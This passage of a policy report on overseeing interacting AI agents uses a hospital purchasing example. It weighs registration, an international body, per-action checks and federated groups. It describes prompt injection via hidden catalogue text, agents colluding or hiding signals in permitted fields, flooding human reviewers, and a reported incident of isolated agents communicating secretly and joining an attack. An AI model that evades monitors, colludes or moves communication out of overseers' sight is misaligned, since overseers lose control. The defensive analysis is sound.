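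If the hospitals' supplier were in China, the hospitals could use registration to find out which agent had taken an order and who had verified that agent. A provider could also suspend it. But MIIT's account doesn't describe a running total of how much agents commit or a check on what several of them do together. Three registered agents could still place orders worth $105,000, even if each had authenticated the supplier's agent.

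China may add more oversight later. The design includes a service that routes messages between agents, and an authority with access to that service could in principle observe the traffic. SESEC reports that standards for auditing agents and for trading by agents are forthcoming, though it is unclear whether they will be mandatory. SESEC also expects that all AI agents operating in China may soon need a Chinese identifier, which would affect foreign companies' access to the market.

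Central registration may involve several registers, since MIIT refers to identity registration service providers in the plural. If one provider suspended an agent, agents registered with the others would need to learn of the suspension quickly, or they would keep dealing with the suspended agent.

### Proposals for an international institution

A national authority's powers mostly stop at its border, and the hospitals are in three countries. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on controlling the most advanced AI models. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Germany and Singapore. The statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

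- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

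The Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes a framework convention as a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions for cooperation, like the UN's convention on climate change. Balakrishnan said it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wants testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene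 when systems behave unexpectedly.

Support has grown since then, but governments have not committed to a treaty. On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiating a convention (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support before a global dialogue in May 2027.

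These proposals mostly concern developers and their models. An institution like the one the Call describes might learn that a new model had crossed a threshold, but it would not see the orders a hospital's agent places using that model. It could still help the hospitals if all three countries accepted the same independent evaluation, because each hospital could then rely on results for its partners' models without negotiating with their vendors.

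### Setting standards and verifying them

According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Balakrishnan suggested that an international institution for AI might set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does, and conduct verification, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. Standards define what compliance means, verification establishes whether a party complies, and enforcement, a separate function, imposes a consequence if it does not.

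| Job | What it would involve for the hospitals |
|---|---|
| Setting a standard | Every order record gives the buyer, amount and time in the same form |
| Verifying | An inspector compares the German agent's log with the supplier's and looks for missing orders |
| Enforcing | The supplier's agent loses its access until the supplier corrects its records |

Standards can define how an agent proves its identity and what evidence it must leave, but not who has to follow them, who checks compliance or what the penalties are. Biometric Update leaves those decisions to governments. Even a perfect standard for order records would not prevent overspending if nobody had to use it.

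Work on standards is moving faster than work on verification. Before a March 2026 workshop, an expert quoted by the ITU said there was "absolutely no model" for securing agents across providers. Since July, an ITU group backed by 54 governments has been working on identity for people and agents, according to Biometric Update. The ITU's security standards group increased its work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year. These items cover monitoring agents' behaviour, keeping records that auditors can check, and suspending agents.

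Verifying an AI agent would be harder in some ways than verifying a stock of uranium. Inspectors can measure uranium, and it stays where it is unless someone moves it. An agent can change overnight when its vendor updates the model, and once a model's weights leave the developer's control, nobody can recall them. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that an evaluation should cover a model as users will receive it, and that evaluators should revisit it after updates or safeguard failures. An international inspector who followed that advice would need continuing access to the developer. The proposals leave open whether countries would recognise each other's evaluations and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

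### Objections to a single overseer

A central system is a single point of failure. If the marketplace's register stops working, all three hospitals may be unable to order, and an attacker who takes over the register could control every participant. A central instruction can also have much wider effects than its author intended. In June 2026, a US directive about foreign users led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

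Supporters of central oversight can answer that the operator could decide in advance what happens when the system fails. Several organisations could hold copies of the ledger. The hospitals could cap automated orders at $80,000 and reserve $10,000 for telephone orders during an outage, which would keep them within limit A and still let them buy gloves. Copies of the ledger would not stop an attacker with valid credentials from ordering a shutdown, so the operator could require two independent bodies to approve any pause of the whole market.

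Even with a working register, an agent might not obey a command to stop. *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (IANS, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan doubts anyone, even an AI system's creator, has absolute control of its kill switch. The marketplace therefore should not rely on the agent's cooperation. If the marketplace revokes the agent's credentials, the supplier can refuse the agent's orders even if the agent has not stopped.

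Capture is harder to answer, because the overseer needs power to be useful. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. In the hospitals' case, capture could be much more ordinary. If the supplier ran the marketplace, it could record an order as a quotation so that the order did not count towards the $90,000. A state that can revoke an agent's identity for safety reasons could also do so to protect a domestic competitor.

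The usual remedy is to divide the power, for example by having one organisation keep the ledger, another set the thresholds and a third audit both. But hiding the thresholds, which makes evasion harder, also makes abuse harder to detect, because participants cannot tell whether the operator applies them evenly. Disclosing the thresholds to an independent auditor would help, if the operator did not choose or pay the auditor. Dividing the power also moves the arrangement from a single overseer towards a group of organisations that check one another.

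The overseer may also share the weaknesses of the agents it watches, especially if its monitor runs on the same family of models. A message that fools the German hospital's agent might then fool the monitor too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones, but they think this needs more research. They add that the AI judges in their design would need protection from manipulation.

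If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If all three miss the same 10%, that 10% still gets through, and adding more checks with the same blind spot would not reduce it.

The overseer can avoid some shared weaknesses by using checks that do not involve a language model. Persuasive text cannot change the result of a program that adds up orders or checks a digital signature. Such programs could enforce Limit A almost entirely, but not Limit B, because recognising a patient from a ward, a date and a diagnosis takes interpretation. For that, the overseer would do better to use a different family of models from the agents and have a person review uncertain cases.

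A high volume of messages makes human review difficult. Suppose a marketplace handles a million messages a day and its software flags one in a thousand. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 alerts would take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people could do in an eight-hour day. A capable group of agents could also deliberately generate alerts to overwhelm the reviewers, which Tomašev and colleagues recognise as a weakness of relying on human approval.

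Part of their answer is to reduce the traffic through very small taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on taxes economists have suggested for high-frequency trading. They acknowledge that these taxes have drawbacks. They also propose charging for the harm an agent's activity does to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it would make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else.

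Software can handle most of the remaining traffic and refer unusual cases to people. If three hospitals each place a few large orders a week, a person could approve every order. Central oversight is therefore easiest in a small market, but a small market also leaves more activity outside the overseer's view.

Distrust between states is the main obstacle to an international overseer. Balakrishnan himself called it a fundamental problem, because states now compete strategically over advanced technology. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the United States opposed a global regulatory body and urged governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation, though its leaders had not signed the Call two days earlier.

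Balakrishnan answers that countries could begin with cooperation that needs little trust. They could agree on comparable tests and on ways to report serious incidents quickly, even while they disagree about how to govern AI. Distrust can also be a reason to accept verification, since states that trusted one another would have less need for inspectors. But inspectors would need access to models that companies and governments regard as strategic assets.

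*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes. It finds that a central body can be more efficient and carry more political weight than scattered ones, but can also be slow and brittle. A central body may also struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership, because strict rules discourage states from joining. The paper concludes that a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. This argument favours starting with a narrow task, such as incident reports or agent identity, and expanding only if that works.

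Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects that even this would take too long, because companies would carry on as before during years of negotiation over a global agreement. He argues that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable, according to cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments could do this while they negotiated, so it is not a reason to abandon an international body. These measures would also leave limit A unprotected, because three hospitals that overspend a shared budget have not carried out a computer attack.

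## Third view: every interaction is checked

Companies that cannot agree on an overseer can still check each message or order before it takes effect. Each hospital could check what its own agent sends, and the supplier could check what it receives, without anyone giving a third party its full records.

### The moment before an action takes effect

A bad order does no harm until an agent sends it. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around the action-commit boundary, the point at which an agent has produced an action but nothing outside the agent has changed. Software can still inspect the action and stop it there. Every agent has to cross this boundary to affect anything, whoever built it. The check examines the order rather than the model, so a hospital can apply it to an agent without seeing its weights or test results.

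The check doesn't have to recognise an attack either. If hidden text in the supplier's catalogue causes an agent to order 10,000 boxes of gloves, a program that compares the quantity with the hospital's limit will refuse the order without judging the text. Chen and colleagues deliberately don't try to classify every incoming prompt or web page as malicious or harmless.

Timing matters most for limit B because the hospitals can cancel an order that takes them over $90,000, but they can't take back a diagnosis once the supplier has it.

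An action that looks harmless may still complete a harmful sequence. In Chen and colleagues' example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it into a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer, leaking the payroll data. A check on the email will catch the leak only if it has a record of the earlier steps.

### Splitting up dangerous abilities

Checks work better when the agents' design makes their interactions simple to inspect. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that many harms require several abilities at once. An agent that can read private data, read untrusted text and send messages out can be tricked into leaking secrets. If no agent has all three abilities, the leak has to pass from one agent to another, and the operator can log, filter or block the hand-over.

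To protect limit B, the German hospital could divide its purchasing agent into three:

- A records agent reads patient files and produces only a product code, a quantity and a delivery week.
- A catalogue agent reads the supplier's messages and price lists and has no access to patient files.
- An ordering agent sends orders, and accepts only a form with the three fields that the records agent fills in.

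A hidden instruction in the price list would then reach an agent with no patient data to leak. The split also makes verification easier, because a short program can establish that a form contains only a product code, a quantity and a week, while nobody can establish that a model will never disclose a diagnosis, whatever text it reads. Hyland and colleagues describe this as turning some global safety problems into local ones. Each component's contract limits its outputs to a certain class, and a checker only has to test whether a given output belongs to that class.

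Hyland and colleagues are also clear that this doesn't settle the safety of the whole. If components satisfy contracts P₁ to Pₙ, it does not generally follow that the system has the desired property G:

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

Agents can pass forbidden information through a permitted channel. The records agent could hide a signal in its choice of delivery week, and even without one, a rare implant and a delivery week together might identify a patient. Agents that share training data may collude, and a chain of delegations can recombine the abilities that the designer separated. The proposal is a position paper, and its list of future work includes a fair comparison between divided systems and single models. It also assumes that somebody designs the interfaces, but the German hospital can divide only its own agent, not the supplier's.

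### One order from start to finish

Suppose the German hospital's purchasing agent hands a glove order to a specialised ordering agent from another vendor, which then orders 600 boxes for $18,000. Before the order takes effect, the hospital and the supplier have to establish who is placing it, on what authority, and whether the order falls within that authority. They also need a record afterwards.

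Identity comes first because every later step refers to it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It proposes giving each agent one identifier and a short-lived credential, a cryptographic proof that the agent controls that identifier. It advises against fixed API keys, which work like passwords for software, because a key doesn't establish who is using it. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so that hidden instructions cannot lead it to reveal them.

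The supplier also needs to know whom the agent represents. If the ordering agent logged in with the finance director's password, the supplier's records would show that the director placed the order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. Under delegation, the agent instead presents a token, a signed data record that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it.

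*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. The framework extends OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where people choose whether an app may read their calendar.

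A useful grant of authority has to contain quite a lot. Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, listed what each one should record in a November 2026 webinar, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. For the glove order, there would be two grants:

| What the grant records | Finance director to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to ordering agent |
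|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The German hospital | The German hospital |
| Permitted act | Order surgical supplies | Order surgical gloves |
| Limit per order | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Alone or jointly | Alone | Alone |
| Valid until | 31 December | 6 p.m. today |
| May the agent pass it on? | Once | No |

Each entry on the right is the same as or narrower than the one to its left. The ordering agent could not place a $22,000 order, although the purchasing agent that instructed it could.

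### How a signed grant narrows at each step

With signatures, the supplier can verify this narrowing for itself. *SentinelAgent* (2026) formally defines a delegation chain in which each token contains a sender, a recipient, a scope σ (the set of permitted actions), an expiry time, a signature and a hash of the previous token. In a valid chain, the first sender is a person, each token's recipient is the next token's sender, and each hash matches the previous token. These conditions establish who passed authority to whom. For the authority to narrow as well, each scope must be a subset of the one before it, σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ.

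*AgentCap* (2026) describes how a verifier would check such a chain. For the glove order, it would go as follows:

1. The verifier starts with the ordering agent's token, the last in the chain, and checks that the purchasing agent signed it.
2. It compares the token with a copy of the purchasing agent's own limits, taken when the purchasing agent delegated. A token that allowed $40,000 would count as malformed, because it exceeds the $35,000 above it.
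3. It checks that nobody has revoked the token.
4. It repeats these checks at each earlier step, and finally checks the first token against the key of the policy engine, the hospital's own rule-keeping software.

The order fails if any link is invalid at that moment, and the verifier never relies on an earlier result. Separate rules determine which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many steps a chain may have.

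South and colleagues handle delegation between agents differently. In their example, a project management agent sends an accounting agent a request and describes its limits in ordinary language. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This can handle instructions that nobody has put into a fixed format, and it suits organisations with different systems. But the protection depends on the second agent interpreting the limits correctly and on somebody noticing if it doesn't. South and colleagues consider natural language too unreliable to be the only control, and recommend backing it with structured permissions for resources. The hospitals can put amounts and dates into signed fields, but not an instruction such as "order early if supplies look tight".

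None of this is standard practice. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable delegation chain. OAuth is designed for cases where a person consents at the time and authority passes only once, from one client to one server. According to *AIP* (2026), only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow its scope, and separate organisations cannot verify each other's tokens unless they have already linked their systems.

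Sources disagree about how much OAuth already records. *AIP* holds that exchanging one token for another leaves no trace of the original chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the token exchange standard has fields for listing the parties that acted. Both may be right in practice, if many systems leave those fields empty. *Bounded Agents* adds that listing the parties does not by itself narrow permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which surveys the proposals, describes narrowing permissions at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

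### What happens to the order next

The order now reaches a policy enforcement point, the component that an action must pass through and that applies the rules to it. The hospital's enforcement point might check that the product is gloves, the amount is below $20,000 and the form contains no patient data. The supplier's would check the chain of grants. Eichholtzer described three ways for a service to verify such a chain. The service can keep the authorisation records itself, ask an authoritative outside source, or accept signed evidence that the agent brings with it. Finland's Suomi.fi service works the second way, letting online services ask in real time whether one person may act for another.

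Then both sides record the decision. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that existing audit logs often capture isolated events and don't consistently show the delegation behind them. They want records that link what the user intended, who delegated what, which permission applied and what the agent did. With such a record, the finance director could trace the 600 boxes back through the ordering agent to the grant the director signed.

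### How OpenAgentFlow makes a decision

OpenAgentFlow is a working prototype of the decision step, and the most thoroughly tested system of its kind considered here. It sits between the agents and the tools, apps and services that carry out their actions. Whatever form an action takes, such as a tap on a screen, a call to a program or a tool request from a language model, the system describes it in a record with nine fields:

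| Field | What it would hold for the glove order |
|---|---|
| Session | This week's restocking task |
| Agent | The ordering agent |
| Channel | A tool |
| Action type | A tool call |
| Target | The supplier's order form |
| Payload | 600 boxes, $18,000, delivery address |
| Provenance | The quantity came from the stock system |
| Context | The rules that apply to this task |
| Time | 14:05 |

The rules refer to these fields, not to any particular agent's software, so the hospital can switch to another vendor's agent without changing its rules. A new kind of tool needs a connection that intercepts its actions and fills in the record.

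The enforcement point then applies up to four stages. **Written rules** come first and cover what each agent may do, which targets are off limits and which actions, such as payments and deletions, are serious enough to need a review. **Data matching** compares the payload with sensitive patterns and with values seen earlier in the session. **A small language model** assesses cases that the rules and matching leave open. **A final review**, done by a larger model in the main test, decides cases that are still unclear and those a written rule has marked for review. Most stages can allow an action, refuse it or rewrite it to remove the offending part. The two model stages can also escalate it.

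Session memory makes the data matching useful. For example, when one agent looks up a contact and receives a phone number, the enforcement point stores the number and its source. If another agent later puts that number into an email, even with different spacing, the enforcement point recognises it and can refuse the email. The memory applies to particular values, so an agent that has read the contact can still send an email without the number. Removing the number from one message does not erase it from memory. In one test, the system stripped a phone number from a calendar entry, allowed the clean version, and later refused an alarm label that contained the same number.

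To determine where a value came from, the system's rule-based checks rely only on what the enforcement point, or software under its control, has observed. They ignore what agents claim about the value's origin, so a compromised agent cannot get a patient's surgery date past these checks by labelling it as a delivery date.

### What the tests measured

Chen and colleagues ran four main tests, which differed in how realistic they were and in how much they relied on the system's own rules.

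| Test | Cases | Correct decisions | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted actions covered by the rules | 300 | 94.00% | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| Scripted actions with a wider range of threats | 200 | 95.50% | 96.08% | 6.38% |
| Public benchmark, AgentDojo-Traj | 1,220 | 97.62% | 96.59% | 1.96% |
| Live tasks on an emulated Android phone | 98 | 90.82% | 82.50% | 3.45% |

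Most of the 300 scripted cases were either harmless actions or leaks between apps or tools. The rules and data matching alone decided 280 correctly. Most of the errors came from cases that Chen and colleagues had deliberately made hard by disguising a sensitive value or using a harmless order number that resembled a phone number. The second set added threats such as purchases, deletions and the effects of prompt injection.

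In the phone tests, agents operated real apps, which made the results harder to score because some agents strayed from the task. One was supposed to leak contact details by email but never did, and the scoring still counted the system's failure to block it as an error. Two other runs left no usable record and are excluded from the 98 cases. When Chen and colleagues scored what the agents did instead of what they were scripted to do, accuracy rose to 92.86%.

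In a smaller test of whether new rules take effect without changes to the agents, the system got all six basic cases right and 27 of 30 overall. The failures were matching errors, such as treating a few digits as part of a stored phone number. Another test used 100 cases in which the system had no history to match against. The rules and data matching alone missed all 50 leaks. With either model stage added, the system caught them all, though Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't demonstrate general understanding.

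Another 20 cases tested the limits of the session memory, and the system gave the expected answer in 19. Five of the cases contained disguised or unusually worded values, and the expected answer for those was "allow", so passing them confirms a known blind spot.

### What the error rates mean

The public benchmark is the strongest evidence, because other researchers built it. Each of its 1,220 cases gives a user's request, the history so far and an action that an agent is about to take. OpenAgentFlow stopped 340 of the 352 unsafe actions and mistakenly stopped 17 of the 868 safe ones.

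At those rates, it would stop about 20 of every 1,000 safe actions by mistake, and miss about 34 of every 1,000 unsafe ones.

Whether that is good enough depends on how common unsafe actions are. They made up 29% of actions in the benchmark, so 95% of the system's interventions were justified. If only one action in 1,000 were unsafe, then out of a million actions the system would correctly stop 966 and wrongly stop about 19,600, or about 20 mistaken stops for each justified one. A hospital whose agents took 500 harmless actions a day would see about ten false alarms, or 50 minutes of work at five minutes each. The system might be more accurate on real purchasing, since a few written rules cover most of it, but nobody has measured that.

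The missed actions matter more if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give about a 50% chance that at least one succeeded. The benchmark's cases were fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted to the system. A hospital could reduce this risk by suspending an agent after several refusals.

The design of the stages had a large effect. When Qwen3.8-27B, the large model that handled the final review, judged all 1,220 cases by itself, it missed five unsafe actions and stopped 99 safe ones. The staged system sent 502 cases to that model, including 346 of the 352 unsafe ones, and the small model cleared almost all the rest. The staged system missed seven more unsafe actions than the large model alone but stopped 82 fewer safe ones. That may be a sensible trade for glove orders, but a hospital might prefer more false alarms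 when patient data is involved. With Gemini 3 Flash doing the final review, the system missed six unsafe actions and stopped about 8% of safe ones.

The benchmark hardly tested the part of the system that a group of companies would need most. Every case began with an empty session memory, and the data-matching stage played almost no role. The scripted tests did use the memory, but Chen and colleagues controlled the whole environment in those tests, connecting every channel to the enforcement point and recording every source. Their guarantee covers only actions that pass through the enforcement point.

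A check may stop far fewer unsafe actions when it has only part of the history. Chen and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor. On the 200 threat cases, it stopped 95% of unsafe actions with the full session record and 17% with only the current action. A company that checks its own agent's traffic has something in between, which the tests don't cover. If the Singapore agent sends the German agent a surgery date, the German hospital's enforcement point has no observation linking the date to a patient. A label from Singapore identifying the date as patient data would not help, because the matching stage ignores such labels by design. To make that link, the hospitals would have to agree to trust each other's records.

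Agents may also bypass the checkpoint. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A check on each agent's approved channels would not have covered that board. William Zhang, also of the World Bank, concluded that operators should monitor agents' actions both individually and as a group, Biometric Update reports.

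### How far the standards have got

Eichholtzer rated how well existing public infrastructure answers the questions a government service would have to ask before letting an agent act:

| Question | Rating |
|---|---|
| Is the person who approves this really who they claim to be? | Strong, through national ID systems |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent the company? | Weak, and often based on administrative records alone |
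| Does this particular action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

These are one specialist's ratings of government services, so they transfer only loosely to private purchasing, but they fit the rest of the evidence. The hospitals could verify the finance director's identity fairly easily. Prototypes such as OpenAgentFlow and AgentCap can be used to answer the last question within a system that one party has set up, but the supplier has no common service for checking the German agent's authority.

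The ITU's security group has 25 work items on agents, 17 of which began at a single meeting in June 2026, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). They include identity, delegation and the security of agents in public health services. The meeting approved none of them, though it moved one general text on AI security a step towards approval. The ITU's newer group on trust and identity prepares material for standards but doesn't issue them. The Next Web (2026) doubts that this process can keep pace with companies that will set their own standards in the meantime, but accepts that agents from different vendors will need some shared way to prove who they answer to.

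The IETF, by contrast, has too many proposals. Participants had submitted 32 drafts on agents and delegation within six months, seven of them about how delegation should work, according to minutes from June (IETF, 2026). One participant had used Claude to find and sort them because there was too much for one person to read. Since then, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues has become an official working-group document, which gives it more standing but doesn't make it a standard. Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), combines identity across organisations, evidence of consent and delegation over several steps. *WG Review*, a proposed charter for the IETF's OAuth group, would add agents that work across several organisations' systems to the group's remit.

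The World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) Verifiable Credentials standard is already a usable building block. It lets an issuer sign claims about a person, company or agent, and the holder can show only the claims that a transaction requires. The supplier could learn that the agent may order gloves without learning the rest of the hospital's permissions. According to South and colleagues, the standard needs more work to handle renewal and revocation at scale, which OAuth-based systems already do well. GLEIF (2026), which runs a worldwide system of identifiers for companies, proposes a signed credential that would link an agent to a legal entity and its delegated authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working out how to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents.

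### Delay, cost and stale permissions

Critics can object that per-interaction control slows down every action, but the delay depends on the type of check. For written rules and data matching, it is negligible. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 99% of the decisions made at those stages took less than half a millisecond. Model-based checks are much slower. A rival system in the same tests, which sent each action to GPT-4o, took 1.2 seconds on average. In the benchmark, 41% of actions went to final review. If the same share of an agent's actions each needed a 1.2-second check, a task of 1,000 actions would take about eight minutes longer. Such delays would be a nuisance for a coding agent but would not matter for one that places a few orders a week.

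The work involved is a more serious objection for small organisations. Each company has to connect its tools to the enforcement point, write the rules and deal with false alarms. Staff who receive too many approval requests may start granting them without reading them, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. They suggest leaving routine cases to written rules and asking a person only about rare or sensitive ones. The hospitals could also share the work with the supplier by requiring it to check the orders it receives. But South and colleagues warn that the other party's reliability then becomes a critical point of failure. This supplier also earns more when it approves more orders.

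Permissions can also go out of date. Suppose the finance director cancels the purchasing agent's authority at 10:00. If the supplier checks only the signatures on the token, without contacting anyone, the token still looks valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation under such offline checks as extremely hard or even impossible, and discusses two remedies. Tokens could expire after about five minutes, and a cancelled agent could not renew its token. But an agent that renewed at 9:59 could still place orders until 10:04. Alternatively, the supplier could look up every grant in the chain before accepting an order. This would block orders as soon as the authority is cancelled, but longer chains would take longer to check.

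The hospitals could choose between these according to the stakes, accepting a five-minute gap for a box of gloves but waiting for a live check on a $35,000 order. As with a central register, ordering stops whenever the service that answers live checks is down.

Revocation may come too late. If the hospital finds signs that someone has taken over the purchasing agent, the ordering agent below it still has an unexpired token that nobody has revoked. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority that a chain grants from the part of it that an agent should be able to use at the moment. With this approach, a warning about the purchasing agent could restrict the ordering agent before anyone formally revokes a grant. The hospital would have to decide in advance which warnings trigger restrictions, since each false one would delay genuine orders.

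Permissions can also be current and still allow too much. The ordering agent's token permits orders of up to $20,000 until 6 p.m., so five orders at that limit would total $100,000. *Bounded Agents* explains that OAuth decides whether an agent may act when it issues a token, and doesn't account for what the agent does afterward. An enforcement point that keeps a running total would stop the fifth order, but only if all five went through it.

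## Fourth view: groups of organisations share rules and records

A running total protects a budget only if it includes every order, and no hospital's enforcement point receives the other hospitals' orders. The three hospitals and their supplier could agree on one count and on rules for keeping it. Supporters of the fourth view would have any organisations that deal with one another share records and rules in this way, and penalise members who break the rules. Reid and colleagues draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who used "polycentric" for a domain in which several independent authorities operate.

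The hospitals could belong to three overlapping groups. A purchasing group would be responsible for limit A and would include the supplier, because it holds the order records. A data protection group, without the supplier, would be responsible for limit B. The hospitals' banks and payment networks would form a third group and decide which agents may pay. Each group has a defined membership, so everyone in it knows who has accepted the rules and whom the group can suspend.

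### The budget as a commons

A commons is a resource that many people draw on and that any of them can help exhaust, such as the $90,000 budget. Suppose that ordering early saves a hospital $2,000 but costs each of the three hospitals, including itself, $1,000 in later shortages. Each hospital is then $1,000 better off ordering early, whatever the others do, but if all three order early, each ends up $1,000 worse off than if none had.

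Language models seem to fall into this trap readily. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have used it at a sustainable rate. An agent that sees others taking too much may also take more. One hospital cannot fix this by telling its agent to hold back, because the other two agents would order more.

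Ostrom's work on fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems showed that a commons need not collapse. Reid and colleagues pick out three conditions that help to sustain one, and the hospitals could meet them as follows:

- **Monitoring.** The supplier reports every order to a register that all three hospitals can read.
- **Enforceable quotas.** Each hospital may spend $25,000 freely, and the remaining $15,000 is a reserve that a hospital can use if one of the others agrees. Singapore could then place a $40,000 order in a quiet month, which a flat cap of $30,000 each would block.
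- **Graduated sanctions.** After a first violation, the hospital's finance director has to approve its orders for a month. After a second, the hospital loses access to the reserve. After a third, the group suspends its agent.

Penalties can be small when monitoring is good. If the group detects every early order, a penalty slightly above $1,000 removes the incentive to order early. Small first penalties also suit AI agents, which may break a rule because they misread it. Hospitals also have less reason to hide a mistake when the penalty is small.

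The comparison with a fishery is imperfect. Ostrom studied people who could feel a sanction, but an agent can't, so the penalty has to fall on the hospital, which can then reconfigure its agent. It is also unclear whether institutions that worked for fishing communities would work for software that can spend a budget in seconds. Limit B isn't a commons. The hospitals can divide $90,000 into quotas, but they can't do the same with leaked diagnoses because no quantity of those is acceptable.

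### Who applies each control

Reid and colleagues assign each control in a federated arrangement to one of three places. Each organisation governs its own agents. An agreement, such as a contract or a marketplace's terms of use, binds the members. The shared infrastructure, meaning the channels and software through which the agents interact, applies some rules automatically. For example, an ordering system can reject an order that breaks a rule, whereas a member who breaks a contract may face consequences only afterwards.

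| What can go wrong | Each organisation | The agreement | The shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents interpret a term differently | Uses fixed forms instead of free text | Defines the common vocabulary | Rejects messages that don't fit the common format |
| An agent makes a deal that nobody authorised | Sends large commitments to a person | Names an arbitrator and sets cancellation rights | Has both agents confirm the terms, then holds the deal for a clearance period |
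| Data reaches the wrong organisation | Filters outgoing messages and replaces sensitive values with placeholders | Maps the data that should cross between members and sets a joint plan for leaks | Tags data with its origin |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Signs the records of its own agents | Requires members to produce those records in an investigation | Provides shared identities and a log that reveals tampering |
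| Several agents together cause harm | Tests its agent against simulated counterparties | Requires joint tests and incident reports | Provides a test environment and monitors the whole group |

Each organisation keeps a signed log of its own agents' actions, whereas a central marketplace keeps a single ledger. Investigators join the relevant segments of these logs when they need them. This works only if both sides use the same identity for the same agent. Otherwise, "buyer 7" in the supplier's log and the German hospital's own name for its agent would look like two different agents.

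A signature commits the signer to a version of events but does not prove that the events took place. Suppose the German log records an order at $30,000 and the supplier's log records the same order at $35,000. Neither side can now change its account, and the investigator knows that the discrepancy arose between the two systems. If the supplier omits the order, the German entry will have no match. The method fails if both sides omit the order, so a hospital and a supplier could together hide a purchase from the other two hospitals.

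Joint testing lets hospitals run the other companies' agents before relying on them, which no hospital can do alone. The four organisations would connect copies of their agents to a test environment and share the results. They could place several orders at once, offer a bulk discount, and put an invented patient in Singapore's records to see whether any details reach the supplier. They could also plant a malicious instruction in one agent and track how far it spreads, which tests of single agents cannot reliably predict. If a vendor refuses to take part, a hospital can build a stand-in for the missing agent, but the test is then only as accurate as the hospital's guesses about how that agent works. Researchers are still developing environments in which independent organisations can enter their own agents and test them over long periods.

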